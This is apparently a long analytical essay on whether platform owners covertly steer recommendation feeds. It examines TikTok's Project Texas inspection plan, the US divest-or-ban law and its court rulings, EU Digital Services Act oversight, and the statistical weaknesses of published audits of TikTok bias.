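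Inspecting source code is useful only if the running program is built from that code. Programmers write source code, but phones and servers run a translated version, called binary code, which people cannot easily read. A company could show inspectors one set of source code and build its app from another, so someone the inspectors trust has to control the step from the reviewed code to the running program. According to Christopher Simkins, a former Justice Department representative on CFIUS whom TikTok's lawyers engaged as an expert, only USDS and Oracle could deploy TikTok's code once it was in binary form. He said they would also run it in a closed environment to see how it behaved, and keep a full history of the versions they had reviewed. X's published code comes with no similar assurance that it is the code X runs.

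A ranker learns from data, so its behavior can change without any new code. Under the plan, the American ranker would run in Oracle's cloud, where USDS staff would train it. Oracle would monitor the gateways that carried all US traffic and could block any unexpected connection. Simkins argued that ByteDance would have no technical means of reaching the ranker and so could not feed it slanted data.

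Employees can also override the ranker by hand to boost a chosen video. TikTok calls this "heating", and users cannot tell when it has happened. Under the draft, every heating campaign aimed at Americans would carry an identification number and need approval from USDS. Oracle and an independent monitor would check these campaigns against a written rulebook reviewed by a council of outside experts.

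The arrangement was meant to be permanent so that ByteDance couldn't just wait for the inspectors to leave. Perault and Sacks list six outside monitors, including Oracle, a compliance monitor and an auditor who would carry out yearly assessments if CFIUS asked. The government could order a shutdown for certain violations. TikTok expected to spend $1.5 billion setting up the subsidiary and between $700 million and $1 billion a year running it.

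### Two billion lines of code

On 6 March 2023, officials told ByteDance that the plan was not good enough and that it should sell TikTok's American operations. Newman later gave the reasons, the best known being the amount of code. ByteDance had told the government in 2022 that TikTok's source code had 2 billion lines, compared with 10 million for the video-call program Zoom and about 50 million for Windows. Oracle estimated that reviewing the code would take three years even if it stayed the same, and ByteDance updated it regularly. Newman concluded that "perfect review would be an impossibility".

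Reviewing 2 billion lines of code in three years means covering about 1.8 million lines a day. The draft agreement gave Oracle only 180 days for its initial review, or about 11 million lines a day, which is practical only if software does most of the reading. Simkins replied that the industry already works this way. He said automated tools scan all the code and compare any open-source parts with the public originals, while people read selected portions. After that, reviewers need to examine only what has changed. He also called the comparison with Zoom and Windows misleading, because the 2 billion lines covered TikTok's servers as well as its app. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines in 2022. Steven Weber, a Berkeley professor who also gave evidence for TikTok, objected to the standard itself, since no software company could pass a perfect review.

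TikTok has the stronger argument about the size of the code. Once Oracle had reviewed the existing code, its workload would depend on how much changed each week, and the public version of Newman's declaration doesn't include that figure.

But the methods Simkins described are best at finding security holes and malicious code, such as a hidden connection to a server in China. Steering can be a change that would not stand out in an automated scan, like raising the weight of a like from 1 to 1.5 in the earlier example. The review was meant to prevent covert tampering once the ranker was in Oracle's cloud, and Simkins himself wrote that its purpose was "not necessarily to inspect how the recommendation algorithm makes decisions". The draft also provided for a separate audit of the ranker against TikTok's published policies. That audit would have been more likely to catch a tilt, but only if the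 policies were precise enough for a tilted ranker to violate them.

It therefore mattered who wrote the code. Newman objected that the plan still relied on ByteDance engineers in China for "developing and deploying" it. Simkins pointed out that he was wrong about deployment, but TikTok never disputed that the engineers developed it. In *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit appeals court quoted TikTok's statement that ByteDance would remain "completely in control of developing the Source Code". William Farrell, the head of security at USDS, answered that the ranker sat on Oracle's servers in the United States and that his colleagues trained it there. Both statements can be true. Reviewers in Maryland would know that a value had changed from 1 to 1.5, but only the engineers in Beijing would know why. Reviewers could narrow that gap in knowledge by refusing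 any change to the ranking weights that arrived without a stated reason and supporting test results.

### Motives and pressure

Newman argued that even a complete review of the code would miss the misuse of ordinary features such as heating, his main example. Simkins replied that every heating campaign would leave a record for Oracle and the monitor to check. That record would reveal that a video had been promoted, but not why someone chose it. Newman imagined a foreign adversary invading an American ally. Videos attacking America's relationship with the ally might spread because Americans liked them, because TikTok's curators thought them newsworthy, or because Beijing had asked for them. The log entry could be identical in the last two cases.

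The log would be more useful in bulk. With a record of every boosted video instead of a sample, an inspector could run a differential test, comparing how often staff promoted each side of that war with how they had treated similar wars. Curators would find it hard to explain away a consistent preference across hundreds of decisions.

Inspectors might still be unable to find the instruction behind such a preference. Newman noted that Oracle and the other monitors would not be able to see ByteDance's dealings with Chinese officials, and that several Chinese laws forbid companies to reveal what the state has asked of them. An inspector in the United States might trace a change to a particular engineer in Beijing but be unable to trace it any further. This seriously limits the use of inspection for attribution, but it matters less for prevention, because USDS could refuse a suspicious change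 without knowing who wanted it.

Newman, for the government, predicted that USDS staff would not resist demands even if they knew that the pressure came from Beijing. He cited ByteDance's record, including a Forbes report that ByteDance fired four internal auditors in 2022, after USDS was created, for using journalists' IP addresses to track them. Simkins answered that the agreement was not in force, so the company's conduct was little evidence of how the safeguards would have worked. He is right, but the incident is still a problem for any inspection scheme, because the people who abused their access were auditors.

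The two sides also disagreed about whether inspection can substitute for trust. Weber argued that outside monitors exist because trust is missing, and pointed out that the government accepts them even for companies with criminal convictions, such as the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE. Newman's best reply was that TikTok's proper and improper activities would look the same from outside. By contrast, if CFIUS worries about a Chinese-owned business near a military base, it can require a fence, a guard and a logbook, and anyone can see whether they are there. Newman's objection is weaker if records let the monitor compare every ranking change and every heated video with a stated reason, rather than only watch the feed.

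The shutdown power, which TikTok called a "kill switch", had a similar weakness. It applied to listed violations, such as running unreviewed code or keeping Oracle's inspectors out, so American intelligence agencies could not invoke it merely because they believed the ranker favoured Beijing. Simkins replied that officials alone would decide whether a violation had occurred, that TikTok would then have three days to stop, and that Oracle could separately suspend the service over a problem in the code. These powers are substantial if a company breaks the procedure, but a company might follow it perfectly while running a ranker with a slight tilt.

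In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit appeals court treated the dispute over Oracle's review as a matter of judgment and deferred to the government rather than settling it, so its ruling is poor evidence that inspection would have failed. The judges also raised a free-speech objection that neither side's experts had dwelt on, because a government that can halt a platform is involved in its daily operations. An inspector who can block changes to a ranker can influence what people see, and the inspector's government may have its own preferences about that.

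### How much of the plan TikTok carried out

Nobody tested the full design, because the government never signed the agreement. Farrell complained that officials never sent the comments they had promised on the August 2022 draft and did not grant the meetings TikTok requested in December 2022 and February 2023. Newman listed several exchanges from the same months. Meanwhile, TikTok implemented parts of the plan on its own and says it spent more than $2 billion.

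Perault's *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?* (May 2024) reported on the project's progress, relying entirely on what TikTok told him. His research centre had received money from the company. By TikTok's account, USDS had grown from about 700 employees to more than 2,000 in under a year and a half, and every American user was on the version of TikTok that ran in Oracle's cloud. USDS and outside firms reviewed all updates from abroad. Oracle read code at centres in Maryland, Colorado, Britain and Australia, and could shut TikTok down for Americans by cutting off the app's data.

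Other parts were unfinished. TikTok had not yet deleted all the old American data on its foreign servers, and Oracle had not built a planned "wrapper" around the app for extra monitoring. Fortune (2024) found that TikTok had given conflicting dates for completing its secure environment, and a spokesperson then said the company was still isolating American data inside it.

The most important gaps were in the checks on ByteDance itself. USDS had no independent board, and no government office had agreed to receive Oracle's warnings. Two of the six monitors, the compliance monitor and the yearly auditor, did not exist. TikTok said it could not fill these gaps without an agreement, while the government would not sign one with a company it did not trust. As a result, the inspected company still controlled the board under the inspection system that operated in 2024. Source-code review is again a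 main safeguard in the joint venture that took over TikTok's American business in 2026, under terms that US senator Edward Markey (2026) calls vague.

### Inspection under European law

The European Union has tried to get information from inside companies without taking over part of them. Its Digital Services Act puts special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, wherever their owners come from, so TikTok and X face the same rules. A platform can change its ranker at any time without an inspector's approval, but it may have to account for the change afterwards.

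Each of these platforms must assess every year whether its service endangers elections or public debate, among other things, and must pay an independent firm to audit its compliance. The platform then publishes the audit report but may remove confidential passages. A yearly audit is a slow check on a system that changes so often, and the auditors assess whether the company has met its legal duties, not whether the owner has tilted the feed. One duty does come close to covering covert steering, because platforms must tell users the main criteria their rankers apply. A company that hid an important criterion could be breaking the law even if nobody could prove its motive.

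The European Commission, which enforces these rules, has powers better suited to attribution. It can demand internal documents, interview staff who consent, inspect offices, and require a company to explain how it designed and tested its ranker. It can also fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission used some of these powers on X in January 2025. It asked for internal documents about the ranker and recent changes to it, and ordered the company to preserve its records of any further changes until the end of the year. It also sought access to some of X's technical interfaces to examine how posts spread. An order to preserve records makes it harder for a company to lose evidence of steering, though it does not reveal the steering itself. In January 2026 the Commission widened the investigation to cover X's move to a ranker based on Grok.

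TikTok received a similar order in December 2024, after a little-known candidate with a large following on the app won the first round of Romania's presidential election. The Commission then opened a formal investigation into whether TikTok had protected its ranker against coordinated manipulation. The main suspects were outsiders. The Commission did not accuse ByteDance of favouring the candidate, but the same records could help show whether anyone inside the company had contributed.

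The Act also opens some data to researchers outside the company and the government. They can ask for data that is already public, and since October 2025 those vetted by a national regulator can apply for internal data to study risks to society. They must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. With records of what the ranker showed users in different countries, they could run differential tests without using dummy accounts, which the platform can detect and close.

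Platforms have been slow to cooperate. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Two months earlier, it had preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta also made public data too hard to obtain. Internal data is more sensitive, and a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The ranking weights would be the most useful evidence of steering, but they are also among the things a company can most plausibly call a trade secret.

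## The case for changing the owner

Project Texas and the Digital Services Act both leave the owner in control and rely on monitoring. Supporters of a forced sale think monitoring can't be enough when the owner answers to a hostile government. That government can order the owner to steer its system and forbid it to tell anyone. The owner can comply through changes that look like routine tuning, and most of the evidence stays in its files. Because a monitor has no reliable way to tell an honest owner from a dishonest one, supporters see transferring control to someone that government cannot command as the only protection.

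The case for changing the owner holds even if no steering has happened yet. In a declaration in the TikTok *Joint Appendix*, Kevin Vorndran, who led the FBI's counterintelligence division, described China's practice of positioning companies abroad years before it makes use of them. Casey Blackburn, an assistant director of national intelligence, named Taiwan as a potential flashpoint. If Beijing wanted to influence American opinion during a crisis over Taiwan, tilting the feed beforehand would gain it little and risk exposure. Until the crisis, an owner waiting to steer the feed would pass the same audits as one with no such plan. A weekly behavioural canary might reveal the change, but a government may have to make its most important decisions before it does.

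Vorndran also said his own agency, the FBI, would find it difficult to tell whether the videos on a user's screen reflected a commercial setting or a covert instruction from Beijing. The FBI had no agents or analysts assigned to monitoring security agreements of the kind TikTok had proposed.

### What Chinese law requires

American officials cite several Chinese laws. According to the D.C. Circuit, the National Security Law of 2015 requires all citizens and companies to support the national security authorities, and the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires companies to give the state full access to their data and cooperate with its investigations. Casey Blackburn added that the 2015 law defines national security broadly and forbids anyone who complies with a request from disclosing it.

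The officials describe these laws as covering security work and data, not ranking videos. It is reasonable to infer from the laws' breadth that Beijing could use them to order a change to a feed, because a government that treats opinion about Taiwan as a security matter could describe such an order as a request for support.

Informal power may matter more than legal power. Vorndran said Beijing controls parent companies more often through business culture than through formal legal means, and gave an example from April 2018, when Chinese regulators publicly criticised ByteDance for vulgar content on two of its apps and ordered app stores in China to remove them temporarily. ByteDance shut down one of the apps. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised, and the company promised to hire 4,000 more people to monitor and censor content. ByteDance also has an internal Communist Party committee, which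 in 2022 had at least 138 members in its Beijing office, including senior managers. The company's chief editor led it. This is good evidence that the Chinese state can make ByteDance obey in China, but the 2018 case did not involve a foreign audience.

ByteDance's defence relies partly on its corporate structure. The parent is a Cayman Islands company, a Californian subsidiary runs TikTok in the United States, and TikTok says its American security subsidiary must approve any decision to promote or demote a video there. ByteDance also called the fear of manipulation speculative. It argued that China could get the data more easily elsewhere and so was unlikely to compel TikTok to hand it over.

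TikTok's own witnesses weakened the first part of this defence when they argued that a sale was impractical. They described the worldwide app as "highly integrated" with ByteDance and said the American version depended on it. A company's place of registration offers little protection if the engineers who write its ranking algorithm, and their managers, live where the Chinese state can reach them. The officials therefore have strong evidence that Beijing could compel ByteDance, but much weaker evidence that it is likely to.

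### The law of April 2024

President Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on 24 April 2024, after votes of 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. The act forbids other companies to host TikTok in the United States or to distribute and update it through their app stores, but it does not forbid ByteDance to run the app. The prohibitions would begin on 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance had sold TikTok by then or the president granted a single extension of up to 90 days. A later sale would lift them.

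A sale qualifies only if the president finds that no foreign adversary will control the app afterwards, and that the American business will have no operational relationship with former affiliates that a foreign adversary controls. The Act specifically rules out "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". Without that clause, an American company could buy TikTok and keep using a ranker that ByteDance's engineers wrote and updated in Beijing. But the clause also makes a sale harder, because China requires government permission to export the algorithm.

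The Act names ByteDance and TikTok. It also lets the president designate other apps with more than a million monthly users if someone in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea controls them, and a 20% stake can count as control. The president has to report the security concern to Congress but doesn't have to show that anyone has steered the app. This power covers only apps on which users can see what other users post, so a chatbot that answers each person privately may fall outside it.

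### The evidence of manipulation

When TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users challenged the Act, the government defended it on the grounds that China could collect Americans' data and could covertly manipulate what they saw. On manipulation in the United States, Casey Blackburn conceded in a declaration that "we have no information that the PRC has done so". The Justice Department repeated the concession to the Supreme Court in its *Brief for the Respondent* (2024).

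The evidence from other countries was stronger but mostly secret. Casey Blackburn stated that, according to intelligence reporting, ByteDance and TikTok's global arm had acted on Chinese demands to censor content outside China. The government blacked out the details, so the public cannot tell where this happened, what the content was about, or how often it was censored. He also cited outside researchers who had compared hashtags on TikTok and Instagram, but such a comparison can measure a skew without identifying its cause.

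In March 2024 two US senators who supported action against TikTok, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn (2024), urged the government to declassify what it knew about the company. After the Justice Department filed its evidence that July, a TikTok spokesman accused the government of "hiding behind secret information", as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

ByteDance told the Supreme Court that it could not answer vague allegations without seeing the details. The Department of Justice replied that the company did not need classified files to deny having censored content on Beijing's orders. The D.C. Circuit had already called TikTok's silence on this point "striking". The government's reply is persuasive, but the silence proves less than the judges suggested. If Chinese law forbids companies to disclose their cooperation, as American officials say, ByteDance may not have been free to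 give a full answer. The public record contains a sworn statement that censorship happened abroad, but nothing that would let an outsider check it.

### Why the two courts gave different reasons

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Act on 6 December 2024. It assumed that the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a restriction on speech. Under this test, the government must have a compelling purpose and no less restrictive way to achieve it about as well. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the majority, held that preventing covert manipulation was a sufficient purpose even without the concern about data. He acknowledged that the government had no specific intelligence of manipulation in the United States, but thought this "may simply reflect limitations on its ability to monitor TikTok". He wrote that courts should give great weight to the government's informed judgment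 on national security even when concrete evidence is missing. He also rejected warnings to users as an alternative, because secret manipulation is "not a type of harm that can be remedied by disclosure".

Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have applied a less strict legal standard. He pointed out that the United States has restricted foreign ownership of radio stations since 1912. He also argued that the Act does not target any particular opinion, because China might sometimes gain by promoting hostile videos about itself, for instance to justify a move against the United States. An audit that looks only for praise of Beijing would miss this kind of steering.

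The Supreme Court heard *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 10 January 2025 and ruled a week later. All nine justices upheld the Act as it applied to TikTok, but the court relied only on data collection. Stopping China from gathering data on 170 million Americans is unrelated to what anyone says on TikTok, so the Act faced only intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a law serve an important government interest and not burden speech substantially more than necessary. The court found that the Act met both requirements.

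Preventing manipulation was harder to defend as a reason for the Act than protecting data, because it concerns what people see. TikTok argued that this second purpose triggered strict scrutiny of the whole law, because Congress would not have passed the Act without it. The Justice Department asked the court to uphold the Act on data protection alone, and objected to any inquiry into what Congress would otherwise have done. The court applied TikTok's test anyway. It found that Congress would have passed the Act to protect data alone, noting that the House committee's report was overwhelmingly about data. The court therefore did not have to decide which level of scrutiny the second purpose required.

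The court found a data-related reason for banning cooperation over the algorithm, although the ban seemed to address only the fear of manipulation. ByteDance trains the algorithm on users' data, and the government said the company had refused to stop sending American data to China for that purpose. Continued cooperation would keep that data flowing to China. The justices stressed "the inherent narrowness of our holding" and did not use the classified evidence.

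Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in a separate opinion, was glad that the court had not endorsed the other ground, the risk of covert manipulation. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" he wrote. The Supreme Court did not decide whether a risk of covert steering can by itself justify a forced sale.

### Objections to a forced sale

Critics object that an owner's ability to steer a feed is not evidence that the owner has done so. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, warned against knowingly giving up free speech now to guard against a speculative future risk. Supporters reply that a forced sale isn't a punishment, so it doesn't require proof that the owner has steered the feed. Governments commonly restrict who may own sensitive businesses, and the Department of Justice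 listed American limits on foreign ownership of airlines, banks and nuclear facilities.

That is a fair defence of acting on a risk, but if a clean audit shows only that the owner is patient or hides its steering well, no audit can ever count in the owner's favour. Supporters then have to estimate the risk from other evidence, such as the government's power over the company and the company's conduct elsewhere, which is why the secret evidence from abroad matters so much. They also cannot cite the law, or either ruling, as proof that ByteDance steered the American feed.

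Another objection is that Americans have a right to receive foreign speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing to deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. In *Firebaugh v. Garland SCOTUS Injunction Application* (2024), TikTok creators cited a national tradition of letting Americans speak and listen even when a foreign adversary is involved. The ACLU's brief opposing the Act, *TikTok v. Garland* (2024), called the law a prior restraint, meaning a rule that blocks speech in advance.

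Srinivasan answered that the readers in *Lamont* knew what they were receiving. Users of a covertly steered feed don't know it is being steered, so they can't argue against the influence. The Act would also let the Chinese government post whatever videos it liked on TikTok after a sale. This answer works well if a sale goes through. But the government did not dispute that ByteDance could not complete a sale in 270 days, so the Act threatened to take away the whole platform, including millions of videos that had nothing to do with China. Gorsuch added that some Americans may want to work with a foreign adversary in deciding what to say, and that the Constitution protects them too.

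A new owner may also steer. The evidence in the TikTok case includes a 2023 New York Times article about X under Elon Musk. That spring, X removed the labels that identified Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. Over the next 90 days, engagement with those outlets' English-language accounts rose by 70%, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. X made the change openly, so it was not covert steering, and the figure doesn't prove that removing the labels caused the rise. Still, American ownership does not keep foreign governments' messages from spreading on a platform.

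Supporters of the Act can reply that Musk does not take orders from Beijing, and that American courts, journalists and legislators can hold him to account. But American law protects a private owner's choices about what to show and bars the government from forcing a platform to change its political balance. A forced sale can remove one suspected source of covert influence, but users still need outside tests to find out whether the new owner is steering the platform for someone else.

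### Applying the argument to American companies

An official in Brazil or India could make the same case against Meta, X or OpenAI. These companies can change what people see through small adjustments, and they hold most of the evidence of those changes. The comparison with China is fairly close on data, because Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the American government secretly compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad.

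The comparison is weaker for content. The Constitution bars the US government from dictating what a platform shows, and an American company can challenge such an order in open court. Vorndran cited a similar contrast between the two legal systems. But he also said that Beijing mostly works through informal pressure, and Gorsuch complained that the American government has also often "sought to censor disfavored speech online". An owner who shares the government's aims can cooperate without an order. The Constitution protects that owner's freedom to agree with Washington, and gives a user in Brazil no right to a neutral feed. A Brazilian official would therefore have less reason to fear legal compulsion than an American official looking at ByteDance, but similar reason to worry about voluntary cooperation.

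The Act also depends on the United States naming China an adversary, and any government can draw up its own list. Other countries could more easily copy the older American approach to radio, which limited foreign ownership without accusing any particular station. A country that applied the same limit to American and Chinese platforms would be consistent. It would need proof of a deliberate act to claim that an American company had steered its feed, just as the United States would need the same proof against ByteDance.

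A forced sale keeps the government out of a platform's daily operations, which the D.C. Circuit counted in its favour, but the power to approve the buyer gives the government a large say over who runs the platform next. In a country with weak courts and a frightened press, the buyer might be a friend of the president, and the government might then be able to steer the feed more easily than it could under foreign ownership.

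Open-weight chatbots let others take over some of the control without a sale. A Brazilian company could download DeepSeek's model and run it on its own servers. The company would then choose the hidden instructions, search sources, filters and updates, but it would also inherit anything DeepSeek had trained into the weights.

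## Whether a skewed feed shows its owner's hand

A government can defend a forced sale as a precaution, but anyone who accuses an owner of covert steering has to show what caused the skew. Sceptics argue that no published audit of TikTok or X has done so. Their argument depends on a feed being able to lean heavily to one side without anyone at the company wanting it to, not on the owners being honest.

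### How a feed can tilt without an order

A feed can be skewed without its owner steering it. Platforms attract different people, and TikTok's users are younger than most. Creators choose where to post, and a ranker can't recommend a video that nobody uploaded. If Chinese state media publish hundreds of travel videos about Xinjiang, the home region of China's Uyghur minority, a search for Xinjiang will turn up more of them on any platform. Moderators also remove some uploads, and a rule against graphic violence will affect footage of a massacre more than travel videos.

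Ranking posts by engagement can skew a feed politically, because rival camps react to posts differently. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Gault (2026) reported on research suggesting that X drives engagement by making users fight in the replies, and that this affects Democrats more. A feed could therefore become partisan even if its owner had no interest in politics.

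An auditor can test each alternative explanation for a skewed feed, though merely listing them doesn't clear the owner. If state media are flooding the search results, Instagram should show much the same tilt as TikTok. If a rule against violence is responsible, content about massacres in other countries should be just as hard to find.

Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from Hazem Ibrahim, who also led the audit that found a Republican skew on TikTok in 2024. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) tested whether the platform hides one side in disputes over Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, and American immigration enforcement. For most of April 2026, they recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour and divided each count by the account's number of followers. When they pooled the 556,946 hourly records, one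 side seemed to get less reach. The p-value was below 10^-140, so chance would almost never produce such a gap if the records were independent. When they instead compared accounts, using a single figure for each, the gap disappeared.

The pooled analysis wrongly treated repeated readings of the same video as independent, and it failed to account for the larger accounts on the side that looked suppressed. In a made-up example, an account with 10 million followers gets a million views, or 100 per thousand followers, while one with 10,000 followers gets 20,000 views, or 2,000 per thousand. The larger account looks throttled, but TikTok shows most videos to people who don't follow the creator, so views don't rise in proportion to followers. On Israel and Palestine, the side that looked suppressed also posted mostly in Arabic.

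The same audit can support accusations that a platform favours either side, depending on which statistic the accuser picks. Ibrahim and Girmay cite an earlier analysis of TikTok videos about Israel and Gaza in which the average pro-Palestinian video had nearly five times as many views as the average pro-Israeli one, while the median pro-Palestinian video had fewer. A few viral videos can produce this pattern by raising the average while barely changing the median.

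Their result rules out moderate or large suppression by TikTok of one side's accounts on Trump and on Israel and Palestine during one month, but there were too few immigration videos to judge that topic. A 3% penalty on a subject would be far too small for the test to detect, and the test might also miss the demotion of particular posts within an account. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got more reactions per view. This suggests a keener audience, but showing a video only to its creator's fans would also raise its reactions per view.

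### Hashtags on TikTok and Instagram

The best-known comparison of TikTok with an American platform used a method that TikTok had used to defend itself. In November 2023, the company answered accusations of anti-Israel bias by comparing the number of posts under certain hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. The next month, the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American research group, published *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023), which applied the same method to subjects that matter to Beijing. The institute compared 60 hashtags and expected 1.5 to 2 Instagram posts for every TikTok post because Instagram had more users.

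| Subject of the hashtags | Instagram posts for each TikTok post |
|---|---|
| Pop culture | About 2 |
| American politics | More than 2 |
| Support for Israel | 6.2 |
| Ukraine | 8.5 |
| Uyghurs | 11.1 |
| Taiwan | 15.3 |
| Tibet | 37.7 |
| Kashmir | Less than 1/600 |

The institute, known as NCRI, saw "a strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or demotes content according to the Chinese government's interests.

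The method's basic weakness is that it counts the posts people uploaded and the platform left up, so it doesn't measure promotion or demotion. TikTok could halve the audience of every video about Tibet without changing the count, unless creators stopped posting as a result. A lower count could mean that TikTok deleted videos or that fewer people posted them.

NCRI also compared lifetime totals for platforms of different ages. Instagram opened in 2010, while TikTok became widely available outside China only in 2018. Suppose Instagram users posted about Tibet a million times before 2018 and 200,000 times since, while TikTok users have posted about it 100,000 times since 2018. The ratio since 2018 is the expected 2 to 1, but the lifetime ratio is 12 to 1, even without any suppression. Ibrahim and Girmay add that NCRI didn't adjust for where each platform operates or who uses it. For example,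 TikTok left Hong Kong in 2020, so people there could no longer add to TikTok's total for Hong Kong hashtags.

Ibrahim and Girmay report that two critics of NCRI, Matzko and Harwell, responded to it with placebo hashtags, which are hashtags on subjects in which Beijing has no stake. If one of these shows a gap as wide as Tibet's, the gap can't be a reliable sign of Chinese interference.

The platforms' ages don't explain everything in the table. Most posts supporting Ukraine date from after Russia's invasion in 2022, when both platforms were already huge, yet the ratio was 8.5. A sceptic has to attribute this to differences between the two audiences, which NCRI didn't measure. The Kashmir figure is harder to interpret because one hashtag, #standwithkashmir, had more than 225 million posts on TikTok, about ten times as many as all the other political hashtags in the sample combined. NCRI doubted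 that this could happen without TikTok's knowledge and consent, but spam or an error in the TikTok advertising portal that supplied the numbers could also produce it. The comparison gave good reason to test what TikTok shows people, but it didn't test the ranker.

### Searches from new accounts

Researchers from NCRI and Rutgers University then ran a more direct test, reported in *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues, 2025). They opened 24 new accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, all posing as 16-year-olds in the United States. In July 2024 they searched for "Uyghur", "Xinjiang", "Tibet" and "Tiananmen" and aimed to collect the first 300 results for each term on each platform. Two analysts classified each of the 3,435 videos as favouring the Chinese Communist Party, criticising it, or being neutral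 or irrelevant, and a third settled disagreements.

For every term, TikTok returned less criticism than either American platform. It also tended to return more irrelevant videos, which the researchers suggest could distract users from a sensitive subject. But it didn't consistently return more pro-party material, and for "Xinjiang" it returned less of it than both rivals. If TikTok was steering its search results, it did so mainly by leaving out criticism.

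The researchers also checked whether TikTok's users simply disliked critical videos. Critical videos drew nearly four times as many likes and comments as favourable ones, yet favourable ones outnumbered them nearly three to one. Multiplying these two ratios gives a rough measure of the mismatch between the results and what users liked. It is about 12 for TikTok, 2.5 to 4 for Instagram, and 2 to 3 for YouTube. Some mismatch is therefore normal even on platforms without a Chinese owner, but TikTok's was several times larger.

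This is stronger evidence than the hashtag counts because it measures what the platform showed and includes two comparison platforms. But it doesn't account for supply. Likes per video measure popularity, while the number of search results also depends on how many such videos exist. If tour companies post a thousand clips of Tibet for every ten that exiles post, a fair search may return mostly scenery, even if each exile's clip gets more likes. If TikTok has as few posts about Uyghurs and Tibet as NCRI's earlier work suggests, its search engine has less critical material to find. The two studies therefore can't count as separate pieces of evidence against the ranker.

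The average number of likes for critical videos may also be too high, because a search that finds only a few of them is likely to find the most popular ones. The engagement comparison left out watch time, although TikTok's leaked scoring formula includes it.

Finkelstein and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and say they can only speculate about the cause. ByteDance might want to please the party, Beijing might have applied pressure, or the shortage might be an accident of TikTok's design. They think the evidence makes manipulation plausible, which is fair, but it doesn't show who or what caused the shortage, because all three explanations would lead to the same search results.

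The same team surveyed 1,214 American adults and found that people who spent more time on TikTok rated China's human rights record more highly. The correlation was 0.33, so time on TikTok accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Heavier use of every other platform in the survey was also associated with higher ratings, and TikTok's correlation was not significantly larger than Instagram's. Adjusting for age, ethnicity, politics and time on other platforms weakened the link to TikTok but did not eliminate it, and a link to Facebook also remained. TikTok may have changed people's minds, or people who already liked China may have enjoyed TikTok more. Even proof that TikTok changed opinions would not show whether ByteDance had arranged the videos that changed them.

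### A theory that fits either result

NASK, a Polish state research institute, repeated the search test in Polish. Krzyśpiak, Kowieski and Mazek (2026), in *Algorithm Manipulation*, created six TikTok accounts and searched for six sensitive subjects twice a week from July to October 2025, recording the first 20 results each time. Only 1% of the results for "Xinjiang" and 1% for "Tibet" criticised China, compared with 77% for "Tiananmen Square massacre".

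The Xinjiang figure fits the suspicion that TikTok protects Beijing, but the Tiananmen figure looks like strong evidence against it, because Tiananmen is among the subjects China censors most heavily. Krzyśpiak and colleagues suggest that ByteDance may have chosen not to protect Beijing on Tiananmen in order to make the platform look independent. They also describe some permitted criticism as a "safety valve", and suggest that the mostly neutral results for Taiwan may be deliberate, to avoid accusations of censorship.

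A clever censor might well let some criticism through as a deliberate concession. But evidence supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false, so allowing for concessions makes a lack of criticism weaker evidence of steering. Suppose that a search on a sensitive subject has a 90% chance of returning little criticism if TikTok is steering its results, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Finding little criticism then triples the odds of steering, and finding plenty cuts them to a seventh of what they were. If the theory instead allows for concessions and gives each result a 50% chance under steering, finding little criticism multiplies the odds by only 1.7. Someone who began by thinking steering 20% likely would move to 43% under the stricter theory but only to 29% under the flexible one.

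The concession theory would be more useful if it predicted which subjects TikTok would give up. The March 2023 hearings offer a partial test. American politicians questioned TikTok's chief executive about Tiananmen, which might explain a concession on that subject. But as the Network Contagion Research Institute notes, they also raised the Uyghurs, and the Xinjiang results contained almost no criticism. Krzyśpiak and colleagues answer that Xinjiang is now a higher priority for Beijing. That may be true, but it is another explanation offered after the results were known.

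The search terms offer a simpler explanation. "Massacre" is a word that critics of the Chinese government use, while Xinjiang is also a travel destination, and travel videos made up 57% of its results. The study's search for "re-education camps in China" supports this explanation, since 94% of the results about the camps were critical of China. But 89% of all the results for that term had nothing to do with the camps. TikTok might be burying the subject, or it might have few Polish or English videos that match the phrase. Running the same searches on Instagram and YouTube, or searching for abuses in other countries, would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the study did neither.

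The sample was also smaller than the 1,620 recorded results for "Xinjiang" suggest. Three accounts each collected 20 results on 27 occasions, so a video that stayed near the top throughout would count 81 times. State media also complicated the results, because propaganda about Xinjiang peaked in September, when Chinese outlets around the world were celebrating the autonomous region's 70th anniversary. Krzyśpiak and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the algorithm alone or a large number of propaganda channels produced the overall results.

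### Republican videos in the 2024 campaign

The most careful audit of TikTok examined American politics rather than China. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports the final results of 323 experiments with dummy accounts. Accounts that started on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts that started on Democratic ones. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did, and much of it attacked Democrats.

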